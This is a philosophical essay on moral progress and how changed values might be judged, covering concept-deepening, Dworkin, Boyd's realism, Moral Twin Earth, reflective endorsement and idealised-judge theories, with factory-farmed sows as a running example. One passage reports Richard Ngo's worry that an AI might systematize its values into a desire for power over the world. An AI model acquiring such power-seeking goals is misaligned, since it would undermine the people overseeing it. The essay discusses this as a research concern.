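Moody-Adams (1999) argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper grasp of concepts they already have, and that moral practices improve when people put this understanding into effect. On this account, an extension is correct if it captures more fully what people were trying to pick out with the concept. Romans who were shocked by a brutal flogging were responding to something bad, even if they described it as excessive punishment. Someone who thinks harder about the flogging may realise that the shock came from seeing a helpless creature suffer at the hands of someone with power over it, a description that also fits the sow.

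According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), Moody-Adams thinks such progress is always local. We can say that a society has become freer by some conception of freedom, but not that it has become better overall. She could therefore call concern for pigs an advance in our understanding of cruelty without claiming that human values as a whole carried over well.

It is harder to tell whether someone has deepened a concept or changed it. A thoughtful Roman might have decided that cruelty is the abuse of a right to punish, which covers a harsh judge but not a pig farmer. He too could have claimed to understand the concept better than before. To choose between his view and one that covers the farmer, we need some reason to think that one of them captures what matters in the old cases.

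Some critics accept that people can deepen a concept but think progress often happens in other ways, such as when people get better at applying a concept they already have. During the Second World War, some villagers talked of throwing a small Jewish girl, Renée Lindenberg, into a well. A woman who overheard them said, "She's not a dog after all", and the girl lived. The villagers already believed that one must not do such things to a human being, and the remark seems to have made them see that she was one. To protect dogs as well, they would have had to change their idea of who matters.

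People may also need a new concept. From 1969, members of the American women's movement met in small groups to compare their experiences, and many found that troubles they had thought were private followed a common pattern. The term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s. The feminist Gloria Steinem wrote that before women had such terms, these things "were just called life". Moody-Adams could reply that harassment is a kind of injustice, so the new term only deepened an old concept. But a general idea of injustice doesn't include how harassment works or who usually commits it. People had to learn this from particular cases, and what they learned changed their idea of injustice.

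Something similar happened with farm animals in 1964, when Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* made many British readers aware of factory farming as a single system with its own methods and motives. The government appointed a committee, which recommended in 1965 that farm animals should at least be able to turn round, groom themselves, get up, lie down and stretch their limbs. Many of Harrison's readers already thought that people could be cruel to pigs, but without the idea of a factory farm, they had thought of cruelty as a bad-tempered farmhand beating an animal with a stick.

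Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges the view that people first gain a moral insight and then change their practices to match. According to *The dynamics of moral progress*, beliefs and institutions change together, mainly because the social and economic conditions under which people judge have changed. That seems plausible for animals, since it is easier to condemn the crate if one's living doesn't depend on it. But this objection is about how people come to extend a concept, and they could reach a correct extension either way.

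### Sharing a concept and disputing what it requires

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained how people can share a concept while disagreeing about what it covers. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a father who tells his children to treat other people fairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean to limit the instruction to them. If a child later convinces him that something he used to think fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction had ruled it out all along. In Dworkin's terms, the father asked for fairness, which is a concept, and his own view of what fairness requires is his conception of it.

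Dworkin was thinking partly of cruelty. In 1791 the United States added a ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" to its constitution. Hanging was then a common penalty, so some lawyers concluded that the ban can't apply to the death penalty. Dworkin answered that the ban's drafters had appealed to the concept of cruelty, so judges should ask whether execution really is cruel. If the drafters had wanted to ban only the punishments they themselves thought cruel, they could have listed them.

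His later book *Law's Empire* (1986) set out a test for choosing between conceptions. The best conception has to fit most of what people have done with the concept and justify their practice by showing it in its best light. He compared this to a novel in which each chapter has a different author. Whoever writes chapter eight can take the story in a new direction, but the chapter must still be the best available continuation of the first seven.

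We can try this on cruelty with three conceptions:

| Case | Enjoying another's pain | Punishing too harshly | Causing severe suffering without a good enough reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A master whips a slave for fun | Yes | No | Yes |
| A judge has a boy flogged for stealing bread | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employer half-starves his servants to save money | No | No | Yes |
| A surgeon operates before the days of anaesthetics | No | No | No |
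| A farmer keeps a sow in a crate | No | No | Yes, unless cheaper pork is a good enough reason |

People have long called the master, the judge and the employer cruel, but not the surgeon. Only the last conception fits all four cases. The employer's case shows that someone can be cruel for money, without malice.

Someone might propose a rival conception on which the victim must also be human. It fits these four cases equally well, but it excludes a carter who beats his exhausted horse, whom people also called cruel. A defender could then include horses but leave out pigs. We then have to ask whether that distinction is justified. The obvious reason to object to the beating is that it hurts the horse. A crate also hurts a sow, and the fact that we eat pigs doesn't affect how much they suffer.

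This seems a strong argument, but it depends on our view of what makes the practice worth having. A Roman who valued order above mercy might think the practice looked best as a restraint on officials. Dworkin accepted that interpreters have to draw on their own values, but still thought one interpretation could be the right one. His test is at least better than asking whether we approve of our values, because a conception we like can fail to fit the practice, as would one that called surgeons cruel just because we dislike surgery.

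### Words that refer to more than their users know

People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H₂O. If a traveller had found a different clear liquid and called it water, he would have been wrong, even though nobody alive could have shown it. The word's reference depended on the stuff in the rivers and wells as well as on what speakers believed about it.

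Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words in his 1988 paper "How to Be a Moral Realist". Roughly, he holds that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, beliefs that people pass on to one another, and deference to experts. Two communities can therefore define a word differently and still be talking about the same thing.

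Suppose needless suffering has mostly guided people's use of "cruel", because they could hear the screams and see the wounds. Then "cruel" refers to causing needless suffering, and Seneca had a poor theory of cruelty. An ancestral speaker who saw nothing cruel in tormenting an animal could have been wrong about what his own word applied to. We could confirm that the crate is cruel largely by finding out what it does to sows and whether farmers could manage without it.

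The problem of the frog and the fly arises here too. Human and animal suffering both come with cries and struggling, so it isn't obvious whether human suffering or suffering in general guided the use of the word. Boyd would look for the property that people have gradually learned more about by using the word. That may favour suffering in general, since much of what we know about pain applies to pigs as well as people.

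### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think Boyd's theory fails to count some real disagreements as disagreements. Their argument adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". When one of them says that water is XYZ and a chemist on Earth says that it is H₂O, they aren't contradicting each other, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

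Now imagine a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. The objection then runs:

1. On Earth, what guides people's use of "good" is whatever produces the most happiness.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, it is whatever conforms to certain duties.
3. If a moral word refers to the property that guides its use, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
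4. So when someone from Earth calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and someone from Moral Twin Earth denies this, they don't disagree.
5. But they plainly do disagree.
6. Therefore, moral words don't get their reference in this way.

Horgan and Timmons (1996) give a version with Martians in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. They add that if the two species met, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call it chauvinistic to build one group's standards into the meaning of such words. They also think the problem arises on Earth. Putnam described a colleague who thought all government spending on welfare was wrong, and they identify the colleague as Robert Nozick. Putnam and Nozick had both thought hard about the question, and more thought seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different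 standards guided their use of "wrong", Boyd's theory seems to imply that they meant different things by the word and were not really disagreeing.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that the objection overlooks a condition in Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to goodness, some people must be fairly skilled at finding out about goodness, and their use of the word must reflect this. So we should ask what would happen if both planets went on reasoning without bias.

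If the two planets' views converged, the same property was probably guiding both, and Boyd can accept that they had disagreed about it. If their views never converged, at least one planet must have failed to get closer to the truth about goodness, perhaps because "good" plays a different role there, its people started with too many false beliefs, or their methods don't suit the subject. In each case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that the two planets mean the same thing by "good".

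The reply works well if the two planets would come to agree, but less well if they wouldn't. Suppose some foragers had reasoned as carefully as anyone could and still saw nothing cruel in tormenting a captured enemy. Most of us would say they disagreed with us about cruelty, and it would be strange to learn that they had been discussing something else. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend such reactions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain them away.

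Even if Väyrynen is right, the verdict on the crate depends on what our ancestors would have concluded about it after enough unbiased thought. If they would have come to share our view, some of them were wrong about their own word. If not, their word may have referred to something else, and calling the crate cruel would neither follow nor violate their usage. We can't test what they would have concluded, and a standard that relies on ideal agreement has other problems.

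### Whether human flourishing is a natural kind

Boyd's theory also needs a property for "good" to refer to. He suggests a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or whatever keeps them together. David Brink, whom Horgan and Timmons also discuss, similarly ties moral properties to human survival and flourishing.

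Boyd models human flourishing on health. Someone who sleeps and eats well is also likely to have more energy and recover faster from illness. These things go together because of how bodies work, and doctors can make surprising discoveries about what health includes. If flourishing is similar, it is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects real causes and supports reliable predictions. Otherwise, it may be more like "weeds", plants that have little in common except that gardeners don't want them.

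The evidence is mixed. Friendship seems to support health, and both make it easier to work. But the happiness surveys rank countries differently depending on what they ask, which suggests that some parts of a good life are only loosely connected. Boyd can allow for this, since he expects such clusters to be imperfect. He compares borderline cases to populations halfway between two species, which we could not assign to either one however much evidence we had. So even if his theory is right, some extensions of moral words would remain undecided.

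A cluster can also be real without being good. Under a well-run tyranny, informers, obedient courts and a censored press sustain one another, and a political scientist could make reliable predictions about the system, but nobody would conclude that "good" refers to it. We pick out friendship and health because they matter to us. So human flourishing may be a real pattern, but we need our interests to explain why it should guide us.

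Boyd's cluster consists of human goods, so on that definition the sow's crate is bad only if it somehow harms people. We could add a cluster for pigs, which might be easier to describe, since pigs that can root, explore and build nests are generally better off. But a tapeworm presumably also has conditions in which it does well, and few people think they wrong one by taking a pill to kill it. Since both animals can do well in their own way, we need a further reason to include the sow and leave out the worm, such as her capacity to suffer.

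*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a related objection by Sharon Street. She argues that if another community's word "good" refers to a different property from ours, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of the word is better. Timothy Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on their minds, and Boyd had made a similar point. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help someone who knows that the crate is cruel in one sense and not in another, and has to choose which sense to live by.

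### Replacing a concept with a better one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that we should sometimes design a better concept instead of asking what a word already means. In 1950 he called this explication. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, as simple as possible, and similar enough to the old one that we can use it in most of the same cases. His example was "fish". People once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea, but zoologists found that a narrower concept supported many more general truths. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was right or wrong.

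We might explicate cruelty as "causing severe suffering that one could avoid at reasonable cost". This definition still covers the old clear cases, and a court could apply it to a farm. Carnap's requirement of similarity would rule out a concept that no longer covered the master with the whip. But P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept doesn't answer the questions people asked with it. Someone who wonders whether crates are cruel may not care whether the crates meet a new definition.

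Lawmakers face this problem too. Many American states exclude common farming practices from their animal cruelty laws. This makes the law more exact and stays close to what farmers already meant by "cruel", but it also means that a practice can become exempt by becoming common. Carnap's requirements don't clearly show what is wrong with this, because a concept can be fruitful for one purpose and useless for another.

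Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, asks what reasons we could have for using one concept instead of another. He compares concepts to software. We can check whether a computer applies its rules correctly, and also whether it has the right rules. Similarly, we may object to the terms in which a person thinks even if her beliefs are all true and well supported. For example, a farm manager may never say anything false while describing his pigs only as "production units" with a certain "feed conversion rate".

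Queloz is mainly interested in concepts that both describe and evaluate, which philosophers call thick. Calling someone cruel, for example, says something fairly specific about what he did and usually gives a reason to stop him. Queloz proposes judging concepts by the needs they serve, given what their users care about and the circumstances they live in. Some philosophers instead think a concept is good if it matches the structure of the world, as the concepts of physics aim to do. Queloz points out that a moral concept also affects how people act, so we have to look at the effects of using it.

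A foraging band may have needed a concept of cruelty mainly to restrain violent people whom everyone could see. A modern society also has to deal with severe suffering that nobody intends and few people witness. A concept of cruelty that required pleasure in another's pain would be of little use for this, so extending it to factory farms looks like an improvement to anyone who cares about suffering.

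But people who don't care about pigs have no such need, and the pigs don't use concepts. Slave owners may well have needed an idea of natural inferiority to keep their position and their peace of mind. If we appraise concepts by the needs they serve, we therefore also need a way to judge those needs, or we could end up recommending whichever concepts suit the people in charge.

### The view that moral words are remnants

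All of these accounts assume that our moral words make enough sense to extend or repair. Elizabeth Anscombe doubted this in her 1958 paper "Modern Moral Philosophy". She argued that talk of what we morally ought to do made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver, and that many had kept the words after giving up the belief. She compared this to people still calling one another criminals after they had abolished and forgotten criminal law.

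Alasdair MacIntyre made a broader version of this claim in *After Virtue* (1981), using the example of taboo. When Captain Cook's sailors reached Polynesia in the 1770s, they were surprised to find relaxed sexual customs alongside a strict rule against men and women eating together. The islanders told them that eating together was taboo, but couldn't explain what this meant. MacIntyre suggested that the rules had once made sense within a system of beliefs, and that by Cook's time only the prohibitions remained. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, apparently without much difficulty. MacIntyre thought that "good" and "right" might also have lost the beliefs that once made sense of them, which would explain why modern moral arguments never end.

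If "cruel" is a remnant of this kind, it is a mistake to ask whether we have extended it correctly. Islanders who had forgotten the point of a taboo could still argue about whether it covered some new food, but nothing would make one answer better than another.

Murdoch (1961), in *Against Dryness*, also complained that modern people had suffered "a general loss of concepts", including those that earlier people had used to picture the virtues. Unlike MacIntyre, she thought moral progress comes from enriching and deepening our concepts, which is close to what Moody-Adams later argued. But Queloz (2024), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, holds that losing concepts can matter as much to progress as gaining them. For example, few people regret losing the concept of lese-majesty, the crime of insulting a king.

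The history of taboo is also more complicated than MacIntyre's use of it suggests. The sailors' failure to get an explanation may partly reflect how little of the islanders' language they knew. In Hawaii, the taboos still had a point for at least the king's cousin Kekuaokalani and his followers, many of whom died with him in battle defending the old system.

The concept of cruelty seems unlikely to be a remnant. Anscombe wanted people to replace "morally wrong" with more specific words such as "unjust", and "cruel" is similarly specific. A critic of the crate can point to a sow that can't turn round and spends hours biting the bars, whereas the islanders could tell the sailors only that eating together was taboo. Anscombe might still have asked what the critic adds by saying that this is also morally wrong.

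## Judging by what people endorse on reflection

By the standard of reflective endorsement, a change in values is sound if the people who now hold the values still approve of them after examining them, learning where they came from and seeing what they lead to. For example, someone who thinks keeping sows in crates is cruel might learn that people first needed the idea of cruelty to restrain violent men in small bands, and still be glad that she applies it to pigs. Another person might learn the same history and decide that he has been sentimental about pigs.

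Endorsing one's values on reflection is harder than just liking them, because people can lose confidence in a value when they learn more about it. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) discusses the satirist Bernard Mandeville's suggestion that politicians invented virtue to control people. She thinks this might be a reasonable account of how morality began, but that people who believed it would stop feeling bound by morality, because few would give up what they most wanted in life to suit a politician.

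### From Hume to Rawls

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we judge people's characters with a moral sense, which comes from sympathy, our tendency to share the pleasures and pains of others. He added that this sense gains force when, "reflecting on itself, it approves of those principles, from whence it is deriv'd". People think well of sympathy, so they trust their moral feelings more when they learn that sympathy produced them. Korsgaard finds a general test in this passage, under which a mental faculty's judgements have authority over us if we approve of the faculty when we use it to assess itself. Reason fails the test, in Hume's view, because the more we reason about its reliability, the less we trust it.

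The philosopher Harry Frankfurt applied a similar idea to single desires in 1971. As Sider summarises it in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving, one of whom hates it and hopes not to act on it, while the other is happy to give in. If both take the drug, only the first acts against his own will.

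Korsgaard uses the term "reflective endorsement" for a test of morality as a whole. On this view, morality has authority over us if we know the true explanation of our moral feelings and still find, all things considered, that we have reason to accept their claims.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), was more concerned with whether someone's values fit together. A person reaches what he called reflective equilibrium when her general principles agree with her considered judgements about particular cases, after she has revised each in the light of the other. An essay on Peter Singer in The New York Review of Books describes a case where a principle and a judgement conflict. Singer's principle seems to explain why we must rescue a child drowning in front of us, but it also seems to require far greater sacrifices to save hundreds of distant children. Most people accept the first demand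 and balk at the second. Rawls's method allows them either to keep the principle and blame their reluctance on self-interest, or to take the reluctance as a sign that the principle is wrong.

Approving of a value in general may not settle how to apply it. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a more recent will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily destroy it. She has read Hume, so she believes she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts tend to weaken a system everyone needs. But destroying the will would stay secret and seems to do only good. She is glad to have a sense of justice, yet she sees no reason to obey it here. Korsgaard concludes that we have to examine each motive as it arises. Likewise, an official who approves of family feeling in general must still decide whether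 he approves of it when it tempts him to give his brother a job.

### Reasons that don't stop at the border

Reflection can extend a value to people it used to leave out. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, explains how this could happen without anyone intending it:

1. People who live in a group have to defend their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" won't persuade anyone else.
2. To give a defence that the whole group could accept, I have to count my own interests, and those of my family and village, as no more important than the similar interests of other members.
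3. I can then ask why the interests of my society should matter more than those of another. "Because it's mine" is the kind of answer I have already rejected.
4. I should therefore give equal weight to the similar interests of all human beings and, by the same reasoning, of all animals that can feel pleasure or pain.

Singer would stop there, because he can't see how cutting down a tree could matter to the tree.

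Singer also considers the objection that a group often does better by ignoring outsiders, so its members may want only reasons that other members can accept. He answers that reasoning is like an escalator, which people may step onto meaning to go a few metres and then find hard to leave. One of his examples is France, which used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The revolutionary assembly ended this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code soon limited inheritance rights to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same rights, but France dropped that condition in 1819. This history fits Singer's argument, though a wish to attract foreign money might partly explain it.

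The third step is the most doubtful. A patriot can say that everybody should put their own country first, which treats all countries alike and doesn't require her to claim that hers matters more. Singer would then ask why anyone should adopt her rule. If the reason is that it makes everyone better off, the rule depends on equal concern for everyone. If she simply prefers it, her preference counts no more than anybody else's. He also finds it mysterious how a moral rule could be true regardless of its effects on anyone. These are serious points, but they concern what morality could be based on, and a patriot can disagree with them without being inconsistent.

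People who accept the whole argument may still not act on it. Singer thinks that reasoning has some influence on what people do, because most are uncomfortable with inconsistency, but that older desires are often stronger. He notes that 94% of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them surely reasoned just as well as those who did.

### Old values as special cases

Reflection can also merge several values into one. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how people come to see their old values as "examples or special cases" of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo worries mainly that an AI might do this badly, for example by turning curiosity and a liking for useful tools into a desire for power over the world. His clearest example, though, is utilitarians, who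 start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Jeremy Bentham, one of the first, said that reading Hume on the virtues made him feel as if scales had fallen from his eyes, and he concluded that usefulness was the test of every virtue.

Suppose a woman feeds her children, shares with her neighbours and repays favours. She notices that all three usually make somebody better off, and decides that making people better off was the point of them. For a while her behaviour hardly changes. She knows what her children need and lives with them, so looking after them is an efficient way to do good. Then she learns that the price of a new bicycle for her son would protect dozens of other children from malaria. Her original values allowed her to buy the bicycle, but her new value of making people better off probably doesn't.

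Duties to kin are easy to lose in this way. The eighteenth-century anarchist William Godwin imagined a fire in which you could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books brought wisdom and joy to thousands, or his valet, who is your father. Godwin said you should save the archbishop. Singer recounts that Godwin later conceded we would scarcely blame someone who saved his father, since love for one's father leads to many good actions. But Godwin still thought it would be better to save Fénelon. He had kept love for one's father as a useful disposition but dropped the idea that being someone's son is itself a reason to save him.

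Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which is how much people preserve their old values. Utilitarians give up a lot of their old values for simplicity, and most people would give up less. Values can also become narrower. Someone who at first cares about friendship in general may end up caring mainly about a few particular friends.

In *Outsiders*, Singer makes a further argument for giving up special duties. He points out that people in many times and places have found it obvious that they owed more to members of their own race or religion, but most modern ethicists don't. If the strength of that feeling wasn't a good enough reason to accept those duties, he argues, the strength of our feelings about fellow citizens isn't a good enough reason either. He is right that a strong feeling proves little. But a person can think hard about duties to her race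 and give them up, then think just as hard about duties to her father and keep them. By the standard in this section, both results are sound if she still approves of them afterwards.

### Biscuits, phones and the pill

People feel very differently about a packet of biscuits and a contraceptive pill, although the two look rather alike if we judge drives by what they were for, because both let people satisfy an old desire without its old effect. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie and wishing you didn't. Many people who overeat or scroll through their phones late at night are in this position. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and found that this substantially reduced their use. They estimated that self-control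 problems cause 31% of social media use.

Most people who use contraception don't want to give it up. They often go to some trouble to get it, and they usually keep using it until they want a child. If they learn that sexual desire spread because it led to children, they are unlikely to stop. By contrast, a man who learns that engineers designed an app to keep him scrolling may well delete it.

This standard therefore separates the two cases roughly as most people would, while allowing for exceptions. A Catholic who feels guilty about taking the pill doesn't endorse taking it, and a gourmet who knows what butter does to his arteries may still endorse eating it. The people in UNFPA's survey who wanted a child but couldn't afford one still endorse that desire, so the problem is their circumstances, not their values.

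However, a person can disown a desire that has nothing wrong with it. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed may wish he were attracted to women. In Frankfurt's terms he resembles the unwilling addict, but many men in his position later decide the shame was the problem. Past experience shapes second-order desires too, and people may reject those desires after examining them.

Concern for distant strangers seems to survive examination in most people who have it, though rarely as strongly as Singer's argument requires. It is less clear that buying pork from factory farms would survive, because many customers would rather not know how the pigs live. Hume wrote that a mind that has failed to do its part for others can never "bear its own survey", and a shopper who turns off a film about pig farming may suspect that he has failed in this way. Loyalty to a nation might or might not survive.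 A patriot who reads that schoolboys favoured strangers because they supposedly liked the same painter might feel less attached to his country, or he might be pleased that people can come to care about one another so easily.

### Two societies that approve of themselves

The main trouble with this standard is that people whose values have drifted can still endorse them on reflection. Francis Hutcheson, from whom Korsgaard thinks Hume got his test, discussed a moral sense that approved of malice. We would deplore it, but we would be judging it with one that approves of kindness. A creature with the malicious sort would presumably be pleased with its own malice and find our kindness contemptible.

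The same thing could happen to whole societies. Suppose two of them descend from the same foraging bands, which admired people who defended the camp and people who cared for the injured. One society now values courage and vengeance above everything else, and the other values the relief of suffering. Each examines its own values honestly and at length.

| What they examine | The warriors' conclusion | The humanitarians' conclusion |
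|---|---|---|
| What their values lead to | Many of us die young, but few die as cowards | Our lives are rather dull, but few of us suffer |
| What they have given up | Pity for enemies, which was a weakness | Glory, which was a waste of young men |
| Where their values came from | Bands that fought hard kept their land, and we honour them for it | Peace and wealth made kindness easier, and we are grateful for both |

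Both societies pass this test, although they would condemn each other. Knowing where their values came from doesn't help us choose between them, because each society judges that history by the values it already holds. If both read the same history of the foraging bands, one would admire the defenders and the other would admire the nurses.

A discovery would shake the warriors' confidence only if it offended something they already care about. Suppose they are proud of obeying nobody, and then learn that chiefs made up the code of honour so that young men would die for the chiefs' cattle. They might abandon the code in disgust, like someone who comes to believe Mandeville's story about virtue. The humanitarians could lose confidence too, perhaps on learning that landowners had encouraged charity to stop the poor from rebelling. Whether a society lost confidence would depend on the accidents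 of its history and on what else its members valued. It is a separate question whether some origins discredit a value even if the people who hold it don't mind.

### Values that fail, and other tests

A defender of the standard can reply that some values fail their own test. Korsgaard's example is the ideals "masculine" and "feminine". People who came to doubt these ideals complained that they were like straitjackets and that nobody who tried to live up to them flourished. They seldom argued that the ideals were false, and many stopped using the words as praise. So honest reflection can eliminate some values, even if it rules out neither the warriors' values nor the humanitarians'.

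We can also combine this test with others. Hutcheson thought we could judge our moral sense from its own point of view, or from that of benevolence or self-interest, but never from outside all three. The British philosopher Bernard Williams suggested thinking of a society's values as a place, and asking whether it is a good one for human beings to live in. Korsgaard illustrates this with a knight who says he will be dishonoured unless he fights a duel. He may be right about his reputation, but we can still ask whether people do well in a society that expects them to fight duels, and psychology and the social sciences could help us answer. As signs that people are suffering from their society's values, she mentions girls who wish passionately that they were boys, and frequent suicides among people who feel worthless.

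This gives us a reply to the warriors. If their sons wake up screaming and their widows beg for the feuds to end, the code is failing many of the people who live under it. The warriors could answer that a short and glorious life is the best kind, and we would be assuming our own values if we judged their lives only by health and safety. But they can't give that answer for widows who disagree.

The result therefore depends heavily on who takes part in the inquiry. Fighting men might endorse the code among themselves, but their wives, servants and captives might reject it. The humanitarians could have a similar problem if they keep pigs in crates, because pigs can't take part in an inquiry. A hypothetical judge who was better informed and more impartial might speak for the pigs, but the verdict would then no longer be that of actual people.

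## Judging by an idealised judge

A hypothetical judge could know exactly what it is like for a sow to live in a crate, which people in a real inquiry cannot. The American philosopher Roderick Firth described such a judge in 1952 and called him the ideal observer. He knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how an act affects everyone involved. He is impartial, dispassionate and consistent in his judgements, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth proposed that when we call an act right, we mean that any ideal observer would approve of it.

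By this standard, a change in values is sound if this judge would endorse it, whether or not any actual person does. He might help us assess the warriors' code of vengeance, because he could imagine a widow's grief as vividly as a fighter's pride and has no relatives on either side. But knowing all about someone's suffering doesn't by itself make a person care about it. Firth's observer is otherwise normal, and normal people differ in what they care about.

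### Advice from a better version of oneself

Many later philosophers replaced the neutral observer with an improved version of the person whose values are in question. In 1986 Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he had full and vivid information about himself and made no errors of reasoning, he would want his actual self to drink water. Railton concludes that drinking water is therefore good for Lonnie. To judge moral right and wrong, Railton uses a similarly informed social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

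In 1989, David Lewis proposed that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He took valuing a thing to mean wanting to want it. Someone judging whether military glory is valuable, for example, would have to imagine the fighting in the trenches as thoroughly as the victory parade. Lewis allowed that different groups of people might end up valuing different things.

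In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they had all the relevant true beliefs and their desires formed a coherent whole. This improved self advises the actual person, and its advice can differ from what it would do itself. Smith borrows the case of a squash player who has lost badly and is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would feel no such anger and would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court. Smith also thought that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would come to want the same things.

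### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He asked what goal a very powerful AI should have, supposing that someone had learned how to give it one safely. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky describes his volition as being for box B, which he would choose if he knew more.

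Extrapolating someone's volition also means predicting what they would want if they thought faster, had the character they wish they had, and had grown up further in the company of other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. If he had outgrown it, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

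The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, rather than by majority vote, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild and confused preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky would also give less weight to wishes that are hard to predict, contradict one another or would make no sense to people today. He would discount instructions more heavily than warnings. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with more.

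This procedure produces a verdict on what the AI should do first, including whether people would want another procedure to replace it. Yudkowsky denies that it has moral authority and describes implementing it as an attempt "not to be a jerk". He also warned that parts of the essay were already out of date.

He included moral growth because he thought values had improved over the last few thousand years and might improve again. But he doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thought marriages between black and white people would disgust most abolitionists, who might wonder whether abolition was wise if it led to this. An idealised judge from 1800 would know much more than they did, but that might not be enough to change the judge's mind.

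### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Let A stand for ancestral values, M for modern values and I for an idealising procedure, such as adding information or removing inconsistency. Then I(A) is what people with ancestral values would come to value if we idealised them, and I(M) is what we would come to value. We can now ask three different questions:

- M matches I(A): would our ancestors, once idealised, accept the values we have today?
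- M matches I(M): would we, once idealised, keep the values we have today?
- I(A) matches I(M): would our ancestors and we end up with the same values?

Comparing M with I(A) comes closest to testing whether ancestral values carried over well. If we compare M with I(M) instead, we learn only whether our own values need improving, and a society whose values had drifted far from its ancestors' could still pass.

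The crate is a good example. Most people now accept it in practice, since they buy the pork. If we count that as the modern value, there are four possibilities:

| I(A) | I(M) | M matches I(A) | M matches I(M) | I(A) matches I(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept crates | Accept crates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept crates | Reject crates | Yes | No | No |
| Reject crates | Accept crates | No | Yes | No |
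| Reject crates | Reject crates | No | No | Yes |

Idealised foragers might learn everything about pigs and still see them as food, while we might reject the crate once we had imagined life inside it, since we already object to cruelty to dogs. The foragers would then endorse our present acceptance of the crate, although we would give it up ourselves. Or foragers who respected the animals they hunted might be appalled by the crate, while we might stay attached to cheap pork however long we thought about it. In both cases, whether modern values pass depends on whether the judge is an idealised forager or an idealised version of us.

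The choice of starting point is harmless only if I(A) and I(M) give the same answer, because modern values then match both or neither. If the answers differ, modern values can match at most one. When a question has more than two possible answers, they might match neither, but the two judges would still disagree about how to correct modern values.

Nobody can idealise a forager and see what happens. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, who is asked how he would want to design an AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky thinks different possible versions of the educated Fred would probably design different AIs, and he wonders whether the original Fred would recognise himself in any of them.

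Some of the best-known evidence against convergence comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. He reported that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that more information might not remove the disagreement between the Hopi and their critics. Moody-Adams later questioned whether an outsider could know a culture well enough to be sure of this. Even if Brandt was right about the Hopi, his informants had not gone through anything like full idealisation.

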